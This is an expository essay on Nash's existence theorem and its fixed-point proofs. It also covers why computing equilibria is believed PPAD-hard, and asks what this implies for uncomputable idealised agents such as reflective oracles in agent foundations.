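# Nash Equilibrium as a Precedent for Existence Results about Agents That Cannot Be Computed

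## The question, and the theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a state of play in which no participant can do better by changing only their own behavior. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, and game theorists came to treat the equilibrium as the standard answer to what rational players will do. Nash's proof contains no practical method for finding one. In the mid-2000s computer scientists gave strong evidence that no fast general method exists, but economists went on using the concept. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers, have used the same kind of mathematics to prove that certain ideal agents exist, or that an object such agents would need exists (the reflective oracle is the main example), although no computer could run them. Given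 what happened with Nash equilibrium, does it count against such a proof that the agent cannot be computed?

How well the concept has survived its difficulties is open to some dispute. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, call it "arguably the most influential idea in the history of economics". They attribute much of that influence to the existence theorem, which let economists design markets and institutions knowing that an equilibrium existed. The praise does not come from a partisan, since Papadimitriou helped prove that equilibria are hard to find. But the three also write that intractability, and the fact that many games have several equilibria, have weakened the field's confidence in the concept.

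### Matching Pennies

A finite game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a numerical payoff for each combination of actions. The payoff measures how much the player wants that outcome. Matching Pennies is about the smallest game that shows why equilibrium is not a trivial idea. Two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 0.

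| Matcher's coin | Mismatcher's coin | Matcher's payoff | Mismatcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 | 0 |

None of these four outcomes is stable, because in each the loser would have won by turning their coin over. A stable outcome is possible only if the players may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a player who uses one cares about the expected payoff. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher plays heads with probability q, the coins agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This probability is the matcher's expected payoff, and the mismatcher's is 1 minus it.

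A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Matching Pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Suppose there were another in which the mismatcher plays heads more than half the time. The matcher would then do best by always playing heads, but in that case the mismatcher would do best by always playing tails, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning excludes a mismatcher who favors tails and a matcher who favors either side. When both play 50/50, each player wins with probability 1/2 whichever side they choose, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

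*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) puts the general condition in a form that is easier to check. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, so no mixture can do better than the best single action, and any weight on a worse action lowers the average. A set of strategies is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies. Checking a candidate equilibrium requires comparing only finitely many numbers.

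Much of the later computational work concerns approximate equilibria, or ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If both players in Matching Pennies choose heads with probability 0.55, the matcher expects 0.505 and could get 0.55 by always playing heads, while the mismatcher expects 0.495 and could get 0.55 by always playing tails. The larger gain is 0.055, so this is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.055. A stricter version, the well-supported approximate equilibrium, requires every action played with positive probability to have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's. The same strategies meet this requirement only if ε is at least 0.1, because the matcher plays tails 45 percent of the time, and tails has an expected payoff of 0.45 while heads has 0.55.

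### The fixed-point theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

A few lines of reasoning are enough to find the equilibrium of Matching Pennies. Nash proved that an equilibrium exists even in games where nobody could find one this way. His proof uses theorems about fixed points. A fixed point of a function is a point that the function maps to itself.

Brouwer's theorem, from the early twentieth century, is that every continuous function from a certain kind of region into itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point that the function maps to itself. A function is continuous if a small change in input never causes a jump in output. The theorem applies to regions that are bounded, include their own edge and have no holes or dents, such as a disk, a square or a solid ball. For example, if someone lays one sheet of paper flat on top of an identical one, crumples the upper sheet without tearing it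 and sets it down anywhere within the edges of the lower one, at least one point of the crumpled sheet will lie directly above the spot where it started. The result fails for a ring, which has a hole, because a small rotation moves every point.

In one dimension the theorem is nearly obvious. A continuous curve that runs from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right one, and where they meet, output equals input. One can find that point by repeatedly checking whether the curve is above or below the diagonal at the midpoint and keeping the half in which they must cross. This test fails in two or more dimensions, because knowing which way the function moves a single point does not determine which part of the region to discard. The classical proof is by contradiction. Suppose a continuous function on a disk moved every point.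 Then for each point x, the ray from the image of x through x would meet the rim. Sending each x to the place where its ray meets the rim would map the whole disk continuously onto its edge while leaving every point of the edge in place. Topologists can show that this is impossible, so the function must leave some point fixed, although the argument does not identify that point.

Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem in 1941 to correspondences, which assign a set of points to each point. A fixed point of a correspondence is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it. Kakutani's theorem requires each assigned set to be non-empty and convex (containing the segment between any two of its points). The graph of the correspondence must also be closed, which means that if a sequence of points xₙ converges to x, and points yₙ in the sets assigned to them converge to y, then y belongs to the set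 assigned to x.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used Kakutani's theorem in a proof about a page long. He treated a full list of strategies, one for each player, as a single point in a space. One list "counters" another if each strategy in it gives its player the highest payoff obtainable against the other players' strategies in the second list. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. The lists that counter a given list form a convex set, because a mixture of best strategies is itself a best strategy. The graph of this relation is closed, because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. Kakutani's theorem therefore implies that some list counters itself.

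Matching Pennies shows what each condition contributes. A point is a pair (p, q) in a square, where p is the matcher's probability of playing heads and q is the opponent's. The matcher's only best reply is heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below 1/2. Because the best reply jumps at q = 1/2, Brouwer's theorem, which requires continuity, does not apply. At exactly q = 1/2, every mixture is a best reply, so the set of best replies connects tails to heads. If players could use only pure heads or pure tails, this connection would be missing and the game would have no equilibrium.

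### Nash's map of 1951

A year later Nash replaced the leap with something smooth, and so obtained a proof that rests on Brouwer's theorem directly. He called it a considerable improvement on the first. The idea is that players should shift toward better actions by an amount that depends on how much better they are, without jumping to the best. For each action of each player, let the gain be the amount by which that action's payoff exceeds the payoff of the player's current mixed strategy, or zero if it does not exceed it. The map then resets the probability of every action by the rule

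new probability = (old probability + gain) / (1 + sum of that player's gains).

The new probabilities still add up to 1, since the numerators add up to the denominator. The map is continuous because the gains vary continuously with the probabilities and the denominator is never below 1. It sends the space of all strategy lists into itself, and Brouwer's theorem covers spaces of this kind, so the map has a fixed point. It remains to show that the fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

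One direction is immediate. At an equilibrium no action beats current play, all gains are zero, and the rule returns the old probabilities unchanged.

For the converse, suppose the map leaves a list of strategies unchanged, and consider any one player. The payoff of the player's current strategy is an average over the actions in use, and the numbers in an average cannot all exceed it. So at least one action in use has a gain of zero. The rule divides that action's probability by 1 plus the sum of the player's gains. Since the action has positive probability and the map leaves it unchanged, the divisor must be 1, so the gains sum to zero. Gains are never negative, so each is zero. This means no single action does better than the current strategy, and so no mixture does either. The same holds for every player, so the list is a Nash equilibrium.

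Suppose both players in Matching Pennies start by choosing heads with probability 0.8. The coins agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is the matcher's payoff. Always playing heads would raise that payoff to 0.8, a gain of 0.12, while always playing tails would lower it to 0.2. One step of the map therefore changes the matcher's probability of heads to (0.8 + 0.12) / 1.12, or about 0.821. The mismatcher gets 0.32 and could get 0.8 by always playing tails, a gain of 0.48, so the mismatcher's probability of heads falls to 0.8 / 1.48, or about 0.541.

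The mismatcher has moved most of the way to 1/2, and it is tempting to suppose that further steps would take both players there.

| Applications of the map | Matcher's probability of heads | Mismatcher's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.821 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 0.824 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.271 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.319 |

The mismatcher overshoots, the matcher follows toward tails and overshoots in turn, and by the sixth step the mismatcher's probability of heads is rising again. The pair circles the equilibrium, and a short calculation shows that it cannot settle there unless it starts exactly there. Let the two probabilities of heads be 1/2 + u and 1/2 + v, with u and v small. To a first approximation, one application of the map turns u into u + v/2 and v into v − u/2. The squared distance from the equilibrium, u² +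 v², becomes 1.25 times as large, so each step takes the pair about 12 percent farther away.

Hofbauer's lecture slides, *Game Dynamics*, collect what mathematicians know about this behavior. When all the gains are doubled, which is equivalent to using payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the map's iterates approach a cycle of eight points. Scaling the gains down to a small fraction gives a small closed loop around the equilibrium. The loop shrinks in proportion to the scaling, but it vanishes only in the limit where players adjust continuously instead of in steps. Repetition does not fail in every game. Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) found in *Dynamics of the Nash Map* that games with two players and two actions each fall into three classes under the map. One class contains the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player has one action that is better whatever the other does, and Kitchens,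 Becker and colleagues (2008) describe the dynamics in this class as trivial in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*. But repetition is not a general method, because it fails on Matching Pennies. Nash needed the map only to have a fixed point, which does not depend on where its iterates go.

Nash used this argument to prove more than existence. Some games have symmetries. For example, two players may have the same actions and payoffs, so that swapping their names changes nothing. The strategy lists that respect a game's symmetries form a smaller region that still meets Brouwer's conditions, and the map keeps points in that region inside it. The region therefore contains a fixed point, so every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries, even if nobody has computed it.

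### What the theorem leaves open

The proofs of some existence theorems include a procedure for finding the thing they prove exists. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009), a survey for readers without a background in computer science, gives the example of matching 1,000 new doctors to 1,000 hospitals so that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that such a matching always exists by devising an algorithm that finds one. Nash's proof provides no comparable procedure. The only candidate is to apply its map repeatedly, but this cycles without reaching an equilibrium in the simplest interesting game.

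The theorem gives no bound on how long an algorithm takes to find an equilibrium. *Elusive equilibria* (Freiberger, 2018) recounts that other mathematicians soon found methods that locate an equilibrium of any given game, but could not show that these methods finish in reasonable time, and in some cases showed that they are hugely inefficient. Nash anticipated the difficulty in his 1951 paper, which works out a simplified three-player poker game with one-card hands and a deck of only high and low cards. In its single equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. This number is irrational, so no finite decimal states it exactly, even though the game's rules involve only small whole numbers. Nash remarked that the work grows rapidly with the complexity of the game, and that anything much more complex might be solvable only by approximate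 computation.

The theorem also does not single out one equilibrium when a game has several. In one of Nash's examples, two players each pick one of two options. Both get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. Both choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second. In a third equilibrium, each tosses a fair coin, and each has an expected payoff of −4.5. If one player aims for the first equilibrium and the other for the second, both get −10, even though each has chosen a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium. Nash called a game "solvable" if this cannot happen, so that players who draw their strategies from different equilibria still end up in an equilibrium. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is solvable, but many other games are not. In another example, the two pure equilibria give the players 1 and 2, or 2 and 1.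 Nash noted that people in empirical tests tended toward the first, which his theory does not explain.

How much these omissions matter depends on the intended use. Roughgarden points out that if players have limited reasoning ability, an equilibrium is a credible prediction of what they will do only if someone can compute it with reasonable effort. Constantinos Daskalakis, who proved the central hardness result with Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, told Freiberger that people should look for constructive proofs unless they never intend to attain the object. Some people who prove theorems about ideal agents might accept that exception, since they want to know whether a notion is coherent and do not plan to build the agent.

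### Non-constructive, intractable and uncomputable

The argument from Nash equilibrium to ideal agents depends on distinguishing several complaints about existence results that writers often conflate. Freiberger notes that Nash's proof gives no construction and, within a few lines, says that such proofs are useless for practical purposes. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) explains "non-constructive" as "non-convergent", which is a property of Nash's map and not of proofs in general.

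A non-constructive existence proof shows that something exists without giving a usable method for finding it. Another proof of the same theorem may well provide a method, so calling a proof non-constructive does not establish how hard the object is to find.

A problem is intractable if it is computable in principle but, as far as anyone can tell, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants c and k such that, on every input of length n, it halts after at most c·nᵏ basic operations. Roughgarden explains this choice of standard by considering how much a faster computer would help. If the running time grows as the square of the input length, a computer twice as fast handles inputs about 1.4 times as long in the same time. If the running time doubles with each extra unit of input, a computer twice as fast handles inputs only one unit longer,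 and no foreseeable progress in hardware makes large cases feasible. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria is impossible. The evidence for intractability is that the problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, for which researchers have found no fast algorithm.

"Uncomputable" is a far stronger word. No algorithm can produce an uncomputable object, however long it runs. Such objects are common, since there are more problems than programs to solve them. The best-known example is the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

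A crude search can compute approximate equilibria. It divides the range of each probability into steps of one hundredth, lists every combination of mixed strategies on the resulting grid, and tests each combination by comparing payoffs. Nash's theorem guarantees that an exact equilibrium exists, and rounding it to the nearest grid point changes the payoffs only slightly. In a game with two players and ten actions each, some combination on this grid must be an ε-equilibrium with ε no larger than 0.075, so the search is bound to succeed. A finer grid gives any desired precision. Without Nash's non-constructive proof, there would be no assurance that the search had anything to find.

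The same search also shows how slow a correct algorithm can be. With two actions per player, the grid has 101 × 101 combinations, about ten thousand, which a computer can check in an instant. With ten actions, each player has roughly 4.3 trillion mixed strategies on the grid, which makes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ pairs. At a billion pairs per second, the search could take more than half a billion years. Cleverer algorithms are much faster on many games, and the hardness results address whether any algorithm is fast on all of them.

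An intractable problem can still be solved in principle with enough time, so a computer could eventually find approximate equilibria of any particular game. A complete reflective oracle is uncomputable, so no amount of time would produce one. Anyone who defends it by citing the history of Nash equilibrium has to explain why a concept's survival despite intractability is evidence that it could survive uncomputability.

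## Why finding an equilibrium is believed to be intractable

### Problems that always have a solution

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but that method almost certainly fails for Nash equilibrium. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, where the task is to make each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the formula is true, or to report that no such assignment exists. Nobody knows a quick way to find such an assignment, even though checking one is quick.

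A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two fast procedures. One turns any input of A into an input of B, and the other turns any solution of that new input back into a solution of the original. If a reduction exists, B is at least as hard as A, because a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. Satisfiability and thousands of other problems are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all of them.

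Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game also belongs to NP. Roughgarden explains that once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, we can find the probabilities by solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. Each player's probabilities must make the actions the opponent uses equally good for the opponent, and no other action better. An exact algorithm can therefore try every pair of action sets until the system has a solution. With ten actions per player there are about a million pairs, far fewer than the 10²⁵ combinations in the grid search described earlier. But this method is also exponential, and with fifty actions per player there are about 10³⁰ pairs.

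Unlike satisfiability, finding an equilibrium is a total search problem: every input has a solution. Factoring is another, since every whole number above 1 has prime factors. Nimrod Megiddo observed that a total problem in NP is very unlikely to be NP-complete, and he and Papadimitriou published this in 1991. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, gives his argument. Suppose satisfiability could be reduced to finding an equilibrium. The reduction would turn any formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game would reveal whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. If the formula has none, its game still has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and that equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If every unsatisfiable formula had such a proof, NP would equal the class coNP, which complexity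 theorists consider almost as unlikely as a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

Megiddo's argument applies only to problems that are both total and in NP. The traveling salesman problem is total, since a shortest tour through a set of cities always exists, and finding that tour is at least as hard as every problem in NP. It is not a counterexample because, as Goldberg (2011) points out in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, there is no known quick way to check that a given tour is the shortest, so the problem is not known to be in NP.

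The argument no longer applies when one asks for more than just any equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which both players get at least a given payoff. In Nash's example where two players get 1 each for matching choices and −10 for differing, the answer is yes for a payoff of 1 and no for a payoff of 2. When the answer is no, there is no equilibrium to offer as proof, so the problem can be hard in the same way as satisfiability. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is also NP-hard, and therefore as hard as satisfiability, and so is finding one that uses a particular action. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied further questions of this kind in 2003. Finding any equilibrium at all is easier, and measuring the difficulty of that task required a new class of problems.

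### Following a path to its end

Papadimitriou proposed in 1994 sorting total search problems by the reason a solution must exist. If a total problem has no easy algorithm, the proof that it always has a solution must contain a non-constructive step. Daskalakis and colleagues observe that in all the known cases this step is one of a few simple principles. One is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if a function maps n things to n − 1 values, two things must share a value. The principle behind Nash equilibrium is that a finite path with a beginning must also have an end.

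The End-of-the-Line problem captures this principle. An instance consists of two circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor. A circuit is a fixed network of logical operations, and each of these takes a string of n bits and returns another. The 2ⁿ possible strings are the nodes of a graph, with an arrow from v to w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Every node has at most one arrow in and one out, so apart from isolated nodes the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. The string of all zeros has an outgoing arrow but no incoming one, so it is an end of some path. The task is to find any other end, defined formally as a node x with P(S(x)) ≠ x (no outgoing arrow), or a node x other than the string of zeros with S(P(x)) ≠ x (no incoming arrow).

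With three bits the whole graph fits in a table.

| Node x | S(x) | P(x) | Position in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | The known end |
| 101 | 011 | 000 | Inside the path from 000 |
| 011 | 110 | 101 | Inside the path from 000 |
| 110 | 110 | 011 | Last node of that path: a solution |
| 010 | 111 | 010 | First node of another path: a solution |
| 111 | 111 | 010 | Last node of that path: a solution |
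| 001 | 100 | 100 | On a cycle |
| 100 | 001 | 001 | On a cycle |

Applying S three times to 000 gives 110, but a solver could return 010 or 111 instead. The input contains only the circuits, which may be short even when the graph is enormous. With 100 bits, the path from the known end could have about 10³⁰ nodes, and a computer taking a billion steps per second might need 40 trillion years to reach the other end. A faster algorithm would have to work out from the circuits where some path ends without following it.

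PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. The letters stand for "polynomial parity argument, directed version". The parity argument is that each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD.

### Sperner's lemma

Placing Nash equilibrium in PPAD requires finding such a path inside Brouwer's theorem. Sperner's lemma provides one, as rock-paper-scissors can illustrate. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If both players use the same mixed strategy, Nash's map, which shifts probability toward actions that do better than the current strategy, changes both players' strategies in the same way, so a single strategy describes the whole state. The possible strategies fill a triangle whose corners represent always playing rock, always playing paper and always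 playing scissors.

A grid that divides each side of the triangle into four parts has 15 points and 16 small triangles. Each grid point gets the label of the action whose probability falls most under Nash's map. For example, the map takes the strategy with probabilities 0.5 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.25 for scissors to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Rock's probability falls most, so this point gets the label R. The same calculation at the other points gives the following pattern.

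| Probability of scissors | Labels, from no paper on the left to no rock on the right |
|---|---|
| 1 | S |
| 3/4 | S S |
| 1/2 | S S P |
| 1/4 | R R P P |
| 0 | R R R P P |

We can treat each grid edge that joins an R to a P as a door. The bottom row has exactly one door, between its third and fourth points. A walk that enters there reaches a small triangle labeled R, P and P. Its other door leads to a triangle labeled R, R and P, whose other door leads to a triangle labeled R, P and S. The walk stops there because a triangle with all three labels has only one door. This last triangle contains the equilibrium, in which each action has probability 1/3. The walk uses Nash's map only to label points and never iterates it, so it does not matter whether the iterates converge.

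By Sperner's lemma, some small triangle has all three labels whenever the labeling follows two rules. Each corner of the large triangle must have its own label, and a point on a side may have only the labels of that side's two corners. The labeling from Nash's map follows both rules because the probability of an unused action cannot fall. The proof of the lemma uses the fact that doors to the outside occur only on the side between the R corner and the P corner. Suppose there is just one. A walk that enters through it cannot revisit a small triangle, because no triangle has a third door, and cannot leave the large triangle, because it has already used the only way out. The number of triangles is finite, so the walk must stop, and it can stop only in a triangle with all three labels. If the side has several doors, Goldberg adds a strip of triangles along it that leaves only one door to the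 outside.

If the walk always crosses doors with R on its left and P on its right, every triangle has at most one successor and one predecessor. A computer can find them from the labels of a few nearby points, so the triangles form an instance of End-of-the-Line.

A small triangle with all three labels gives an approximate fixed point, provided the function does not change too abruptly. Each action's probability falls at one of the triangle's corners, so no probability can rise by much anywhere in the triangle. The probabilities always sum to 1, so none can fall by much either, and the function barely moves any point in the triangle. For Nash's map, an approximate fixed point is an approximate equilibrium. Finer and finer grids produce a sequence of such points, and any limit of the sequence is an exact fixed point, which proves Brouwer's theorem. The same construction works in higher dimensions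 for games with more players and actions.

This proof that an equilibrium exists also gives an algorithm for finding one by following the path, but the algorithm may be very slow. Each additional binary digit of precision doubles the number of divisions along a side and quadruples the number of small triangles that the path might visit. Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis showed in 1989 that, in two dimensions, any algorithm that learns about the function only by evaluating it at chosen points can need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of digits. Repeated halving avoids this growth in one dimension.

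### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson found an algorithm for two-player games that follows a path to an exact equilibrium without using a grid. An action is "settled" if its player does not use it or if it is a best response to the opponent's strategy. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action is settled. The algorithm exempts one action and moves through pairs in which all the others are settled.

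In Matching Pennies, suppose the exempt action is the matcher's heads. The algorithm starts from an artificial point where neither player uses any action, so every action is settled. The matcher then starts playing heads, which makes tails the mismatcher's best response. Tails is now settled both because it is unused and because it is a best response, so the mismatcher can start playing it. The matcher's best response is then also tails, so the matcher starts playing tails and raises its probability until heads is as good as tails for the mismatcher, which happens at 1/2. The mismatcher then starts playing heads and raises its probability until heads is a best response for the matcher, again at 1/2. The exempt action is now settled too, so the algorithm has found the equilibrium in four moves.

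If there are no ties, every intermediate stage has exactly one action that is settled twice, which gives one way forward and one way back. The stages therefore form paths and cycles, as in End-of-the-Line. Each path has two ends. One of these ends is the artificial start and all the others are equilibria, so a game without ties has an odd number of equilibria. Nash's example has two obvious equilibria, one for each matching choice, so it must also have a third.

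Lemke and Howson's algorithm thus gave a constructive proof of Nash's theorem for two players, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel showed that it takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. According to Goldberg, later work established that other methods probably can't find the same equilibrium efficiently either, because computing it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Finding the other end of the particular path that starts at the known node in End-of-the-Line is also PSPACE-complete.

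A fast algorithm might still exist if it could return a different equilibrium. Roughgarden gives the example of linear programming, the problem of maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Its most famous algorithm, the simplex method, takes exponential time in the worst case, but other algorithms solve the problem in polynomial time. The slowness of Lemke–Howson is therefore weak evidence that finding an equilibrium is hard. Stronger evidence would require showing that every End-of-the-Line instance can be encoded in some game.

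### From a path to a game

In 1994 Papadimitriou proved that the three-dimensional version of finding a triangle with all the labels is PPAD-complete. The remaining step, from fixed points to games, took another decade. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it for games with four or more players in work published in 2006. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, and separately Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, extended the result to three players in 2005, and Chen and Deng extended it to two within months. The result is remarkable in part because a game is only a table of numbers. Earlier PPAD-complete problems all had an arbitrary circuit or program in their input, so it was less surprising that they could encode any path.

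The reduction turns an arbitrary End-of-the-Line graph into a continuous function on a solid cube. It cuts the cube into tiny cells and assigns each cell one of four small displacements. Three of them push a point along one of the three axes, and the fourth pushes it back along all three at once. Between cells, the function blends the displacements of the neighbors. A blend can cancel to zero only if it contains all four displacements, so fixed points can occur only where all four meet. Most of the cube has the backward displacement. Thin lines of cells with the other three run through this background, one line for each arrow of the graph. Daskalakis and colleagues arranged these lines so that all four displacements meet only at the unknown ends of paths, so finding a fixed point means finding one of these ends. The function is easy to evaluate because the circuits S and P determine the displacement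 in each cell.

The construction uses a cube because lines in three dimensions can pass one another, while in a flat square some of them would have to cross. Chen and Deng later made it work in a square by reconnecting the two lines at each crossing. This creates no new ends, and although it changes which ends belong to the same path, that doesn't matter because any end counts as a solution.

The next step is to write the function as an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that add, multiply and compare numbers. Each gate then becomes a small game. Every player has two actions, stop and go, and the probability of choosing go represents a number between 0 and 1.

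A gate that multiplies X by Y and outputs Z can be built from four players who each either stop or go. Players x, y and z go with probabilities X, Y and Z. If the fourth player, w, stops, w gets 1 when both x and y go, for an expected payoff of XY. If w goes, w gets 1 when z goes, for an expected payoff of Z. The payoffs of z reward doing the opposite of w. Suppose Z were greater than XY in an equilibrium. Then w would go and z would stop, so Z would be 0, which is not greater than XY. If Z were less than XY, w would stop and z would go, so Z would be 1, which is not less than XY. Z must therefore equal XY in any equilibrium. For example, if X = 0.5 and Y = 0.6, player z must go with probability 0.3. Similar payoffs produce gates for addition and for halving.

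The probabilities of three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube, and a network of gates computes the function's value at that point. Further payoffs force these probabilities to match the output in any equilibrium, so the point is a fixed point of the function. The construction therefore uses equilibria to find fixed points, which reverses the direction of Nash's proof that equilibria exist.

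The gate that compares two numbers can output anything when its inputs are equal. Daskalakis and colleagues call this brittleness and show that no design could remove it. Suppose a gate always output 1 for inputs below 1/2 and 0 for inputs of 1/2 or more. Connecting its output back to its input would leave no consistent value, because 0 would produce 1 and 1 would produce 0. The resulting game would have no equilibrium, which would contradict Nash's theorem. A brittle gate avoids this contradiction because it can output 1/2 when its input is exactly 1/2. Reflective oracles rely on the same freedom when they randomize on questions that would otherwise have no consistent answer. Because of brittleness, the network used in the reduction may compute the function wrongly at some points. The reduction therefore computes it at many points close together and averages the results, so that a few wrong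 values cause only a small error.

At this stage the game has many players, and a full table of its payoffs would be exponentially large. But each player's payoff depends on only a few others, so the proof can divide the players into three groups in which no two members interact directly or affect the same third player. Three new players, which Daskalakis and colleagues call lawyers, each represent one group. A lawyer with m clients has 2m actions, stop and go for each client, and the way it splits probability between a client's two actions encodes that client's strategy. To keep the lawyers from favoring clients that bring higher payoffs, the proof adds a high-stakes side game, related to rock-paper-scissors, that forces them to give every client nearly the same total probability. An equilibrium among the three lawyers then translates back into an equilibrium of the large game, then into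 an approximate fixed point, and finally into an end of a path.

Chen and Deng noticed that the function in the cube can be computed without multiplying two variables. Multiplication makes a player's payoff depend on two other players jointly. Without it, each payoff is a sum of separate interactions with single opponents, so two "lawyer" players are enough to represent all the others. Few people had expected the hardness result to extend to two-player games, since they are in other respects much simpler.

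Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended the hardness result from exact equilibria of two-player games to ε-equilibria where ε shrinks only as fast as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard for such ε even when every payoff is 0 or 1 and each row and column of the players' payoff tables contains at most three 1s. With at most two, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Whether the problem is easier for a fixed ε is a separate question.

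### Exact equilibria with three or more players

In a two-player game with rational payoffs, the equations for an equilibrium are linear once the actions in use are known, so some equilibrium always has rational probabilities. With a third player, expected payoffs contain products of the other two players' probabilities, and the solution can be irrational, as in Nash's three-player poker game.

The multiplication gate can force a player to use an irrational probability in equilibrium, even when all the payoffs are simple fractions. Suppose players x and y go with probabilities X and Y, which another gate keeps equal. Player w expects XY for stopping and 1/2 for going, and x is rewarded for doing the same as w. If XY were above 1/2, w would stop, so x would stop and XY would be 0. If XY were below 1/2, w and x would both go, and XY would be 1. In every equilibrium, then, X² equals 1/2, and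 x goes with probability 1/√2, about 0.707. More elaborate networks of gates can encode the roots of much more complicated polynomials.

For this reason the PPAD results for three or more players concern ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. An ε-equilibrium may be a poor substitute for an exact one. Goldberg reports that Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that in some three-player games an ε-equilibrium can be as far from every exact equilibrium as two probability distributions can be, even when ε is exponentially small.

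Finding a point close to an exact equilibrium appears to be harder than anything in PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that it is at least as hard as deciding which of two lists of whole numbers has the larger sum of square roots. The two sums can agree for many digits before they differ, and nobody has shown that comparing them is in NP. Etessami and Yannakakis also defined FIXP, the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function given by an arithmetic circuit. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for FIXP. If the circuits cannot multiply two variables, the class shrinks to PPAD, for which finding an exact equilibrium with two players is complete.

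Even these problems are computable. An algorithm using polynomial memory can find a point within any desired distance of an exact equilibrium, although it may take exponential time.

### Evidence that PPAD is hard

The hardness result depends on the unproven assumption that PPAD is hard. PPAD lies between P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, and NP. If P were equal to NP, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm, so a proof that PPAD is hard would also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that PPAD is hard, since PPAD might still be easy. Goldberg grants that PPAD-completeness is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness, and adds that when he wrote there were only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones.

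The result also concerns the worst case. If PPAD is hard, no algorithm is fast on every game, but one could still be fast on all the games people care about. The reduction produces hard games full of gates and lawyers, and Roughgarden thinks real games are unlikely to have that structure.

Researchers have several reasons to believe that PPAD contains hard problems. They have looked for fast ways to compute Brouwer fixed points for decades without success. A fast algorithm for End-of-the-Line would have to find shortcuts through exponentially long paths described by arbitrary circuits, and researchers have struggled to analyze circuits in general this way. The 1989 lower bound shows that evaluating the function is not enough to find a fixed point quickly, so any fast algorithm would have to exploit the details of the function's description. None of this rules out a fast algorithm based on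 an unexpected idea. Since 2015, cryptographers have added evidence by proving that a fast algorithm for PPAD would break systems that they have other reasons to consider secure.

Most of these proofs encode a long computation as a path. Each node is an intermediate state of the computation, and its successor is the next state. Finding the end of the path reveals the result, so there is no shortcut to the end if the computation has none. However, a solver could write down a false state and create a spurious end. To prevent this, the construction uses cryptography to attach to each state a short proof that it is the correct one for its position, and disregards strings that lack a valid proof.

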